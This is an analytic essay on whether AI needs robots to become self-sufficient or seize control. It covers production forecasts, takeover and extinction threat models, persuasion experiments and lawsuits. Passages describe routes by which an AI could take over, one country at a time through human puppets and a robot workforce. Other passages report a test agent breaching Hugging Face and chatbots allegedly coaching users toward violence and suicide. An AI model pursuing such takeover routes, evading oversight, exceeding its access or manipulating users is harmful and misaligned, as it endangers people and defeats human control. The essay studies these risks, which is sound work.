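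Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything that wears out, from power lines to data centre roofs. They would also have to grow, at first perhaps by making their own software more efficient so that more copies could run on the same chips. Later they would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out and protect themselves from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

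Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on how clever the AI is. If an AI could run a power station with robots but people still did the work, the AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra doubts that such a gap between what AI could do and what it does would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would hurry to automate their own work. But she expects a period in which people still do odd jobs and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them.

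### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and driverless cars for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. The two debated their forecasts in Asterisk in 2026.

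Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them, as she thinks it was for driverless cars. Lee thinks the bodies are a long way behind too, especially the hands, which have far less feeling and control than human ones. Better AI could put existing robots to work if Cotra is right, so the growth in production would already matter. If Lee is right, companies will have to redesign the robots they are mass-producing, and growth in production won't matter until they do.

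Much of the evidence supports Cotra here. In the RoboDojo tests, people operating robot arms remotely completed every task that the AI mostly failed. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) adds that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. The AI controlling robots may also improve quickly. *Import AI 463* (Clark, 2026) describes ENPIRE, NVIDIA software that lets AI agents run their own experiments on real robots.

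None of this answers Lee's argument about durability, which is the best part of his case. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee compares robots to aeroplanes, which outdo birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Durability matters particularly for self-sufficiency because, with no people left, robots would have to do the repairs.

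Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunch. They worked well, needed no major breakthrough, and seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects maintenance costs and thin profits. His example is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on a successful demonstration, but it is a weaker guide to a world in which AI could do the engineering and maintenance that may have held Starship back.

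Another dispute concerns know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know things like which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do these jobs for profit before AI would have to manage without people, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error.

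Cotra's first reply is convincing for chip factories, which can't keep up with demand, but less so for the thousands of dull products they depend on. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, pointed out that companies have less reason to automate those. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots will learn many physical jobs at around the same time, as language models learned to write essays, hold conversations and write code. Her forecast therefore depends on robots that can handle unfamiliar work, which is what today's models do worst.

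Lee doesn't think companies will have much reason to build such robots soon. For most tasks, a simpler machine can already do 90% of the work more cheaply, as long as a person puts a box of parts next to it. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job this way and hire people for the rest. A factory run like this would stop if those people died.

### What would settle it

Despite the gap between their forecasts, Cotra and Lee would look at much the same evidence over the next few years:

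- how many humanoid robots companies make, what they cost, and how often they need repair;
- how quickly robot hands improve, and whether the obstacle is knowledge or money;
- how well robots cope with changes in their surroundings;
- how much of the work in chip factories, power stations and mines machines do;
- how many people it takes to keep today's AI running.

Nobody seems to know the last number. Cotra guesses it is in the tens of millions and wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes.

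If automation spread quickly but companies made few humanoids, Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential, because he treats humanoids as the "canary in the coal mine". Cotra would care more about how much of the work machines were doing, whatever their shape.

The growth in robot numbers since the debate favours Cotra. She spoke then of about 10,000 humanoids a year, and more than 16,000 were shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Lee said that a rapid rise in numbers would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing". But he was imagining cheap, reliable robots that could do most jobs despite having poor hands, perhaps with bigger knobs on the machines they operated. Most of the humanoids sold so far dance, greet visitors or collect training data, so only part of his condition has been met.

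### The growth arithmetic

Lee accepts that once production of a good robot takes off, its growth is fairly predictable. He thinks replacing people would take between 100 million and a billion robots. The third-quarter figure implies an output of about 60,000 humanoids a year. To make 100 million a year, companies would have to increase this by a factor of

100,000,000 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 1,667

If annual output doubled every year, it would grow 2,048-fold in eleven years and reach 100 million around 2037. If it tripled every year, it would grow 2,187-fold in seven years and reach 100 million around 2033.

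The result depends almost entirely on the growth rate. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimate how quickly output of different robots grew between 2022 and 2025. Applying each rate to humanoids gives very different dates:

| Type of robot | Output doubled every | Years for humanoids to reach 100 million a year at this rate |
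|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 6 months | 5 |
| Four-legged robots | 10 months | 9 |
| Drones | 33 months | 29 |
| Wheeled robots | 42 months | 37 |
| Robotic arms | 98 months | 87 |

Cotra's ten years is close to what the growth rate for four-legged robots implies, while Lee's fifty falls between the figures for wheeled robots and robotic arms. Denain and Rivière don't trust the humanoid rate, because it starts from a few hundred machines and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity. They consider four-legged robots a better guide, since companies buy those for inspection and security work. But growth usually slows as an industry matures, so a rate that holds for three years may not hold for eleven.

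Gears could slow it sooner. Each joint of a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of gears that makes a motor's fast, weak rotation slower and stronger. The world makes about 3 million of one important type a year, enough for 500,000 of the basic humanoids in the report, which use six each. Better hands need many more small gears and could triple the demand for reducers, so fixing the weakness Lee worries about would worsen the shortage. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to expand, and calculate that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if very capable robots create huge demand at the end of 2027. They think 5 to 10 million is plausible. Yearly doubling from 60,000 would give just under a million in 2030, and tripling would give almost 5 million.

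Benjamin Todd is more optimistic in 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?*, which suggests that converted car factories could bring production to a billion robots within five years. Todd bases this estimate on weight. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. Half of that capacity could produce about 840 million 80-kilogram robots a year. But a factory that can press steel into car bodies can't necessarily make the 20 to 40 precise sets of gears that each humanoid needs. Todd also says that today's robots aren't nearly capable enough and that scaling up could take much longer.

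All these calculations count robots made rather than robots in use. If companies made 100 million a year and each lasted ten years, the number in use would eventually level off at a billion. It would level off at 100 million if each lasted one year, and at about 2 million if each lasted a week. A self-sufficient AI with short-lived robots would spend most of its effort replacing them.

The calculations also leave out whether the robots can do the necessary work and whether anyone has automated the mines and chip factories. But they omit robots that build robots too, which could make growth much faster. Denain and Rivière exclude that possibility and assume that people run everything. They estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would require about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, so an AI would still depend on a human workforce for much of this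 growth.

### An economy of machines

Binder's essay estimates how fast an economy could grow once robots can build robots. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore needed to make aluminium. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy that put all its output into making more of itself could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Today's economy can't grow this fast because extra factories are useless without extra workers.

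The estimate uses production methods from 2017 and assumes no new inventions, which makes it cautious. However, it also starts with AI that can do all human work, which is generous because Cotra and Lee disagree about when that will exist. Binder also expects the economy's first doubling to take several years because there are so few robots and machine tools at the start.

Binder argues that a few tasks AI can't do would hardly slow this growth. If people had to do one task in twenty, workers from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. That is a good answer to an economist who doubts the growth, but it doesn't show that AI could keep itself running without people. An economy that was 95% automated could be twenty times larger than ours and still stop within weeks if nobody was left to do the other 5%. Rapid growth in robots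 and output is therefore compatible with Lee's view that people will remain essential.

### Extinction and loss of control

Cotra chose her milestone partly because it is connected to extinction. AIs that wanted to survive would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would die too. This reasoning doesn't cover an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin notes that an AI could kill everybody and itself without robots, and would need them only if it meant to keep running afterwards.

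Killing everyone would be hard. Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's paper on hijacked robots, also led a 2025 study of extinction, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, looking at nuclear war, disease and climate change. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, although a combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone. Ordinary climate change would not be enough, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

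Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met four requirements:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical factories.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing, for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to carry on without people to support it.

The last requirement is there because the first attack would leave survivors. Some communities would cut themselves off from a plague, for instance, and the AI would have to reach them after the societies that maintained its computers had collapsed. By then it would have few people to hire, so robots would make the most difference at this stage. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

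Critics of the study reply that an AI wouldn't have to do everything at once. If it first gained control of the world, it could take as long as it liked to do the rest, and it could order people to build the robots that would replace them. Gaining control might require far less killing. In May 1940 German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, and the country surrendered.

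This is a strong objection to treating the fourth requirement as a lasting protection, because it means an AI could become self-sufficient after a takeover instead of before one. Rulers have always depended on farmers for food, but this has rarely put the farmers in charge. The objection doesn't show that taking control would be easy, since the Dutch surrendered to a large army that had already invaded.

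Loss of control is therefore a separate danger from extinction, and an AI could cause it while still needing people. Cotra also makes this point, and argues against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems cannot cause a loss of control. AI would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown, a list that does not include manual dexterity.

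Lee also has doubts about takeover. In an earlier essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, he argued that a rogue AI would start without the workers, infrastructure and natural resources needed to control the world. When a reader brought up Karnofsky's remote workers, Lee asked how an AI with a trillion dollars and a million virtual workers would build an army. A large factory would need a permit, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and employees would work out what they were making. A remote island would first need ports and an airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce plenty of guns, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

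Lee's argument works well against the idea of an AI that has to build its own army in secret. It is much weaker if governments and companies build the machines and put AI in charge of them, which Lee agrees could end badly. His reassurance depends on people keeping control of the physical world, so it becomes less convincing as they hand over more of that control.

### Robots as maintenance workers

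Turchin describes how an AI might replace the people it depends on without superhuman intelligence or exotic technology. It would take over one country by manipulating people and ruling through human puppets, build a robot workforce there, and only then attack everyone else. Building the workforce would be the most dangerous step for the AI, because other countries could see the factories and bomb them. Turchin thinks this step might take about a year and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. A year seems far too short, given how long Lee and Binder expect much easier kinds of growth to take.

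Turchin expects the workforce to include humanoids, "not as weapons but as operators of human machinery". This is a better reason for the human shape than any in the films. Valves, ladders, lorries and control panels are designed for people, so an AI that suddenly had to use them would save a lot of time with human-shaped robots. In this scenario, drones and diseases kill people, while humanoids do maintenance work. The scenario would support the pathway claim only indirectly, because the robots would help the AI survive the attack but wouldn't carry it out.

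An AI with more time could do without the human shape. Binder expects the workforce of an automated economy to consist mostly of arms on factory floors, self-driving cranes and excavators, and manipulators on wheeled bases. Once machines do the work, companies can redesign the workplace, for example by fixing a tool onto a robot arm instead of giving it a handle. Lee objects that the last few awkward jobs, such as climbing telephone poles or connecting cables in crawl spaces, would still need something like a person.

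### People with earpieces

The AI could also use people for those jobs. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and workers wear cameras and earpieces that tell them exactly what to do. The workers would need no expertise because the AI would supply it. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold.

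Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI would need to keep itself running. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are scattered around the world. If a factory needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that the robots can't.

The fewer people an AI needs to keep itself running, the fewer it has to win over or coerce. Ten million people would be about one in every 800 alive today, while 1,000 could be found in a single small town. Cotra therefore worries about the point when the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, well before it reaches zero. Robots could make an AI takeover more practical at that stage without making the AI self-sufficient.

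### Engineered biology

Cotra's forecast includes a route that hardly involves ordinary robots, in which a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work to produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Turchin lists secrecy, speed and independence from human workers among the attractions for an AI. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggests larger "biorobots". Fruit flies can double their total mass in one to three days, so an AI might breed a huge quantity of small creatures and have them merge and change into large ones, as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly.

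Living things show that machines can copy themselves and repair themselves, an ability Lee finds missing in robots, but not that anyone could design such a machine to run a chip factory. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Another commenter points out that energy could also be a limit, because a factory powered by solar panels can't double faster than its panels collect the energy needed to make more panels. Someone replies that duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles within days, so the limit comes from today's panels, not from physics.

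This route is the hardest to forecast, and nobody could see it coming by counting humanoid robots. Cotra thinks a very low probability for it is hard to justify. She and Lee also disagree about how quickly AI far smarter than the smartest people could discover radically new technology.

### Keeping AI dependent

If dependence on people is a protection, governments could try to preserve it. Lee would prefer to respond to the risk of hostile AI by keeping AI away from weapons and other important infrastructure. He observed in his essay that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. One reader proposed banning robots that can do such repairs, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another suggested allowing repair robots if they had no internet connection and a person on site controlled up to ten of them. The first reader objected that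 inspectors can see whether a robot has skilled hands but can't easily tell whether it is secretly online.

A ban would be very expensive, since the robots it covered would be the ones most worth buying. Binder adds that any country that allowed them would become much richer than those that didn't, so countries would always be tempted to abandon the ban. Inspection would also be harder than the first reader thinks, because if skill comes mostly from software, a robot could pass inspection and learn to replace servers from an update later that day.

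## How AI has done harm so far

The best-documented cases of harm from AI involve computers and conversations, not robots. Hackers have used AI to break into companies, and several families blame chatbots for a relative's death. This fits the view that AI doesn't need a body to be dangerous, but there are so few humanoid robots that they have had little opportunity to hurt anyone.

Much of the evidence people cite in this debate comes from tests. A test can show what an AI can do, but not how often people use it that way or how much damage results.

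### Attacks on computers

In November 2026 Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the hackers' system combined several AI agents and needed no human help at any stage of the break-in. The targets appeared to be French media, entertainment and education websites. Until then, Google had mostly seen hackers use AI to speed up work that people still directed, such as writing fraudulent emails.

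People still decided to attack, and they set up the system that did it, so this was a crime committed with AI rather than a case of misaligned AI. The system was fast but left plenty of traces for investigators. That would be a serious weakness in an AI that had to rent servers and recruit helpers without anyone noticing.

Other cases show how AI can replace a team of skilled criminals. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, July 2026) describes a lone attacker who used AI agents to finish in 72 hours an intrusion that would normally have taken weeks. *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (Beinsure, 2026) describes a larger attack, in which hackers sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites and breached more than 100 companies. Some of the successful break-ins cost about $50. Beinsure is an insurance trade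 website, so its figures deserve some caution, but the low cost is plausible because the agents did work that the hackers would otherwise have had to do or pay for.

Attacks through previously unknown flaws have also increased. Google counted 22 such flaws in use in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. AI is probably part of the reason, but the count doesn't show who or what found each flaw, and August may have been unusual. Many AI-written attacks fail. In October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, and hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most didn't work, and Otto reports that AI had probably written them.

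Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw on a wide scale, using a program that Google believes AI helped to develop. Google thinks it may have stopped the attack by discovering the plan. This is good evidence that criminals are trying to use AI in this way, but it adds little evidence of actual damage.

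A 2026 incident came closer to an AI acting without a criminal behind it. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that an autonomous agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during security testing by OpenAI and gained access to some internal data and credentials. Otto notes that the agent didn't seem to be after specific targets. The incident therefore looks more like a loss of control during a test than the first step of a plan.

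The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on AI risks. Its 2025 edition discussed cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition describes real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups, as the blogger foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos*.

### The model Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating.

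Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the public evidence on two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and working out how to use it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the second skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The estimate is fairly uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend.

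The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they were searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily checked data-transfer software that its maintainers had already examined with other AI tools.

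The sharp rise in flaws found doesn't measure harm, because the organisations were searching their own software. A company that finds a flaw first can fix it before a criminal uses it.

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on attacks with many steps. But the journalist Tom Quinn points out that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could do much against well-defended systems.

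Nobody caused a disaster with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had kept it away from most of the people who might have tried, so the lack of a disaster doesn't show that it was harmless. Epoch AI thinks that if abilities like Mythos Preview's became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

### Changing people's minds

An AI without a body could also do harm by persuading people, and most of the evidence for this comes from experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*, reports one of the largest, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. The model tried to persuade each participant to take one side of a political issue, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated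 their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's opinions 9.4 points more than in the control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. At that rate, a 9.4-point shift would shrink to 3 to 4 points.

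The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The most persuasive setups produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30% of those were inaccurate. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made them more persuasive, since one model that the researchers told to make things up produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

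A small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as GPT-4o after researchers added a system to pick its most convincing replies. People can run such a model on their own computers, where the big AI companies' safeguards don't apply.

American trials published in *Nature* found smaller effects. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved voters' support by nearly four points out of 100. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear the effect would be the same in a real campaign.

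An AI that needs physical work done has to get people to act, not just agree. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can do this, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

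The AI had most of its effect on people who already supported the cause, and it achieved much less when it asked for more effort. In one task, participants could raise money for the organisation behind the petition by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. Those who had talked to the AI about the petition clicked only 2.3 more times on average. The setups that changed the most opinions also didn't produce the most signatures. This suggests that AI is good at getting sympathetic people to do something easy. It doesn't show that AI could talk a stranger into a crime, though an AI wouldn't need to do that to get someone to rent a building or deliver a parcel.

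### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited 3,160 American voters, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, it secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

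The researchers treated their question about a payment of $1,500 a month as an imaginary referendum. The single open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from no effect.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of the people it was meant to persuade had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the website, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

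This explains only part of the difference. On the researchers' full scale, which combines three questions, hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's views vary. The open conversation had an effect of 0.36. If hidden persuasion did nothing to the 40% who never encountered it, its average effect on the others was

0.034 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.057

which is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A few passing remarks are probably just much less convincing than a proper argument.

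Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies. Their result is reassuring about the risk that a company could change its users' politics without their noticing. People would be more likely to notice a less subtle attempt. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

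The result is less reassuring about an AI looking for accomplices. It would need to persuade only a few people who already spent hours talking to it and trusted what it said, not the average voter.

### The trip to Miami airport

Jonathan Gavalas's father sued Google in March 2026. The lawsuit alleges that Gavalas, who lived in Florida, talked to Google's chatbot Gemini as if it were his wife, and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*).

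On 29 September 2025, Gavalas allegedly went to a storage centre near the airport, armed with knives, to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. The Miami Herald reports that the robot was supposed to become Gemini's body, and that the chatbot's alleged instructions named real companies and places. Gemini allegedly told him to stage a "catastrophic accident", destroy the evidence and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, leave no witnesses. No truck came. Gemini allegedly gave him other assignments over the next few days, and he killed himself in early October.

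Google said it was reviewing the claims and that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. It added that Gemini had made clear to Gavalas that it was AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline, but Google acknowledged that "AI models are not perfect".

The Physical AI Safety Institute cites this case as an example of the human bottleneck, because Gavalas gave up waiting and went home. The case doesn't support that argument very well. By his family's account, Gavalas drove for an hour and a half, was ready to act, and didn't refuse, lose his nerve or warn anybody. The plan failed because the truck never appeared, which would have stopped a robot too.

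If the allegations are true, the case is stronger evidence for the opposite view, that an AI can get a person to attempt violence through conversation alone. The harm came from a chatbot, and the humanoid robot was part of a story that the user believed. The alleged instructions read like a thriller, and the case isn't evidence that Gemini had a workable plan or any goal of its own.

Several other lawsuits make similar allegations:

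- The parents of a 16-year-old Californian boy say that OpenAI's ChatGPT coached him in planning his suicide.
- The heirs of an 83-year-old woman say that ChatGPT worsened her son's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her before he killed her.
- In EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), lawyers for a 13-year-old girl say that Gemini helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family.

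The claims in these lawsuits come from one side. Cause is also hard to establish, because so many people use chatbots that some would have had a crisis anyway. The conversations are better evidence than the number of lawsuits, since they show what the chatbot wrote and what the user did next.

Such records may also help companies prevent harm. In June 2025 OpenAI identified the account of a user in Canada whose activity suggested violence, and it considered telling the police. The user got around a ban by opening a second account, and killed eight people in February 2026. The case shows that a company can sometimes see signs of danger months in advance, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed to the killings. In the Gavalas case, the family's lawyer says it is unclear whether Google's human reviewers received the most alarming conversations. A robot that runs its AI on board might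 leave its maker with fewer records to review.

### Accidents with machines

Robots have been hurting people for much longer than chatbots have, mostly by accident. The Physical AI Safety Institute says that for several decades the main danger from robots has been their failure to detect collisions. The dancing humanoid that hit a boy in the face in a viral clip seems to be an example of this older problem. The robot was probably following a routine, so the accident is weak evidence of what advanced AI would do with a body. Apart from weapons, which are designed to do harm, the more frightening uses of robots remain demonstrations and scenarios, such as the hijacked Unitree robots and RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

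The institute is not very worried about robots that constantly fail at their tasks, because nobody will want one at home. It worries more about robots that do well in tests and then cause harm in an untested situation. If it is right, injuries could become more common as robots improve, because people watch a clumsy robot closely and keep their distance but might leave a reliable one alone with a child.

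Judging how dangerous humanoids are requires comparing the number of injuries with the time the robots spend near people. Similarly, a fair measure of a driverless taxi's safety compares its crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads.

The 65,000 hours of work that Agility reports for its Digit humanoid show how much experience this takes. Suppose, purely for the sake of the calculation, that Digit injured nobody in that time. If its true rate were one injury every 21,700 hours, we would expect three injuries in 65,000 hours, and the chance of seeing none would be

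e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

By the usual statistical standard, a record with no injuries would rule out only rates worse than about one injury every 21,700 hours. A full-time worker does about 2,000 hours a year, so this is roughly one injury in eleven years of work. That rate might be acceptable for bruises but not for deaths. The record would also apply only to warehouses and factories, where the people nearby are adults who know the robot is there.

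### Few robots or safe robots?

Any comparison between robots and software has the same problem. More than a billion people use AI, while companies have shipped roughly 50,000 humanoids since the start of 2025. That is about 20,000 users for every robot. If a humanoid were as likely to cause serious harm as one person's use of a chatbot, we would expect about 20,000 chatbot cases for each robot case.

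As an invented example, suppose chatbots seriously harm one user in a million each year, which would be 1,000 cases among a billion users. The table shows the harm to expect from 50,000 humanoids, depending on how dangerous each one is compared with one person's chatbot use.

| Danger of one humanoid | Expected cases per year | Chance of a year with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.05 | 95% |
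| 10 times as great | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100 times as great | 5 | 0.7% |

On these numbers, humanoids could be ten times as dangerous as chatbots and still probably not seriously hurt anyone in a year. If they were 100 times as dangerous, they would almost certainly cause some cases of serious harm, but chatbots would still cause 200 times as many. A newspaper reader could easily conclude that robots were the safer technology.

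The comparison is rough because a robot and a chatbot user are different units. A humanoid that greets shoppers may meet hundreds of people a day, while one in a laboratory meets only a few engineers. Many of the robots sold since 2025 also spend much of their time switched off or under supervision. Harm from robots is also easier to notice, which would make software look safer than it is and robots more dangerous. Someone usually films a robot that hits a child, but the victim of a fraud may never learn that AI wrote the message.

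The comparison will become more informative as more robots come into use. IDC forecasts over 510,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, ten times as many as companies shipped from the start of 2025 to September 2026. If each of those robots were ten times as dangerous as one person's use of a chatbot, together they would cause about five serious cases a year, based on the same invented numbers. A year without any would be good evidence that they were safer than that.

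Criminals have used software instead of robots partly because there are few robots, but also because software attacks are cheaper and easier to carry out at a distance. Anyone can buy a Unitree G1 for $13,500, but the same money would pay for 270 computer break-ins at the $50 that Beinsure reports for some successful attacks, or fewer once failed attempts are counted. A hacker can also attack companies in other countries from home, while a robot can be in only one place at a time and its owner has to get it there.

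This is better evidence against the pathway claim than the low number of robot injuries, because it would still apply if robots were common. A misaligned AI that wanted money or access to computers would have the same reasons to choose software. Software's cost advantage would shrink if an attacker wanted to hurt someone in a particular house and the family already owned a humanoid, because the attacker would have to pay only for the hack.

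## Whether armed machines need a human shape

Criminals can get most of what they want through a computer, but an army often has to destroy something in a particular place, which usually takes a machine. Some people therefore think the robot image correctly shows AI killing through machines but is wrong about what those machines will look like. Amir (2026) takes this view of Ukraine's interest in humanoid soldiers in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, and expects something closer to Wall-E, the little tracked robot in the Pixar film, than to the Terminator, because cost and technical limits favour simpler machines on wheels.

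### Drones that finish an attack alone

Armies put AI on small attack drones mainly because of jamming. The operator steers by watching video from the drone's camera, and the enemy can cut the connection with radio noise. One of Ukraine's two ways around this is to have the drone unwind a fibre-optic cable behind it, which gives the enemy no signal to jam and keeps the operator in control. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

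The other is terminal guidance, in which software on the drone steers the last part of the flight. The website Trench Art dates its large-scale use on short-range drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. A typical attack with a short-range drone goes like this:

1. The operator flies the drone towards the enemy and finds a target on the screen.
2. The operator marks the target, and the software starts to track it in the camera image.
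3. If jamming breaks the link, the software keeps steering towards the target.
4. The drone hits the target and explodes.

If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour, the software steers alone for about 18 seconds, but a person has already chosen the target. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that in mid-2025, drones with this kind of software still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

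Software has since taken on more of the searching. Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) quotes an enthusiastic description of AI that, from a kilometre away, spots a target the pilot may not have seen and puts a square around it. The pilot can still reject the suggested target, but has only seconds to judge it and may find it hard to check.

Ukraine's long-range drones are more autonomous. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the defence ministry says that an operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. The drone can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored terrain data instead of using satellite signals.

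This is hard to reconcile with Kyiv's repeated statement that humans must make any decision to strike, reported in The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. The two are compatible only if sending a drone to a particular square counts as that decision. The Gaze also reports that developers find the software's behavior varies with weather, visibility and electronic interference, which is a good reason to have a person check the target.

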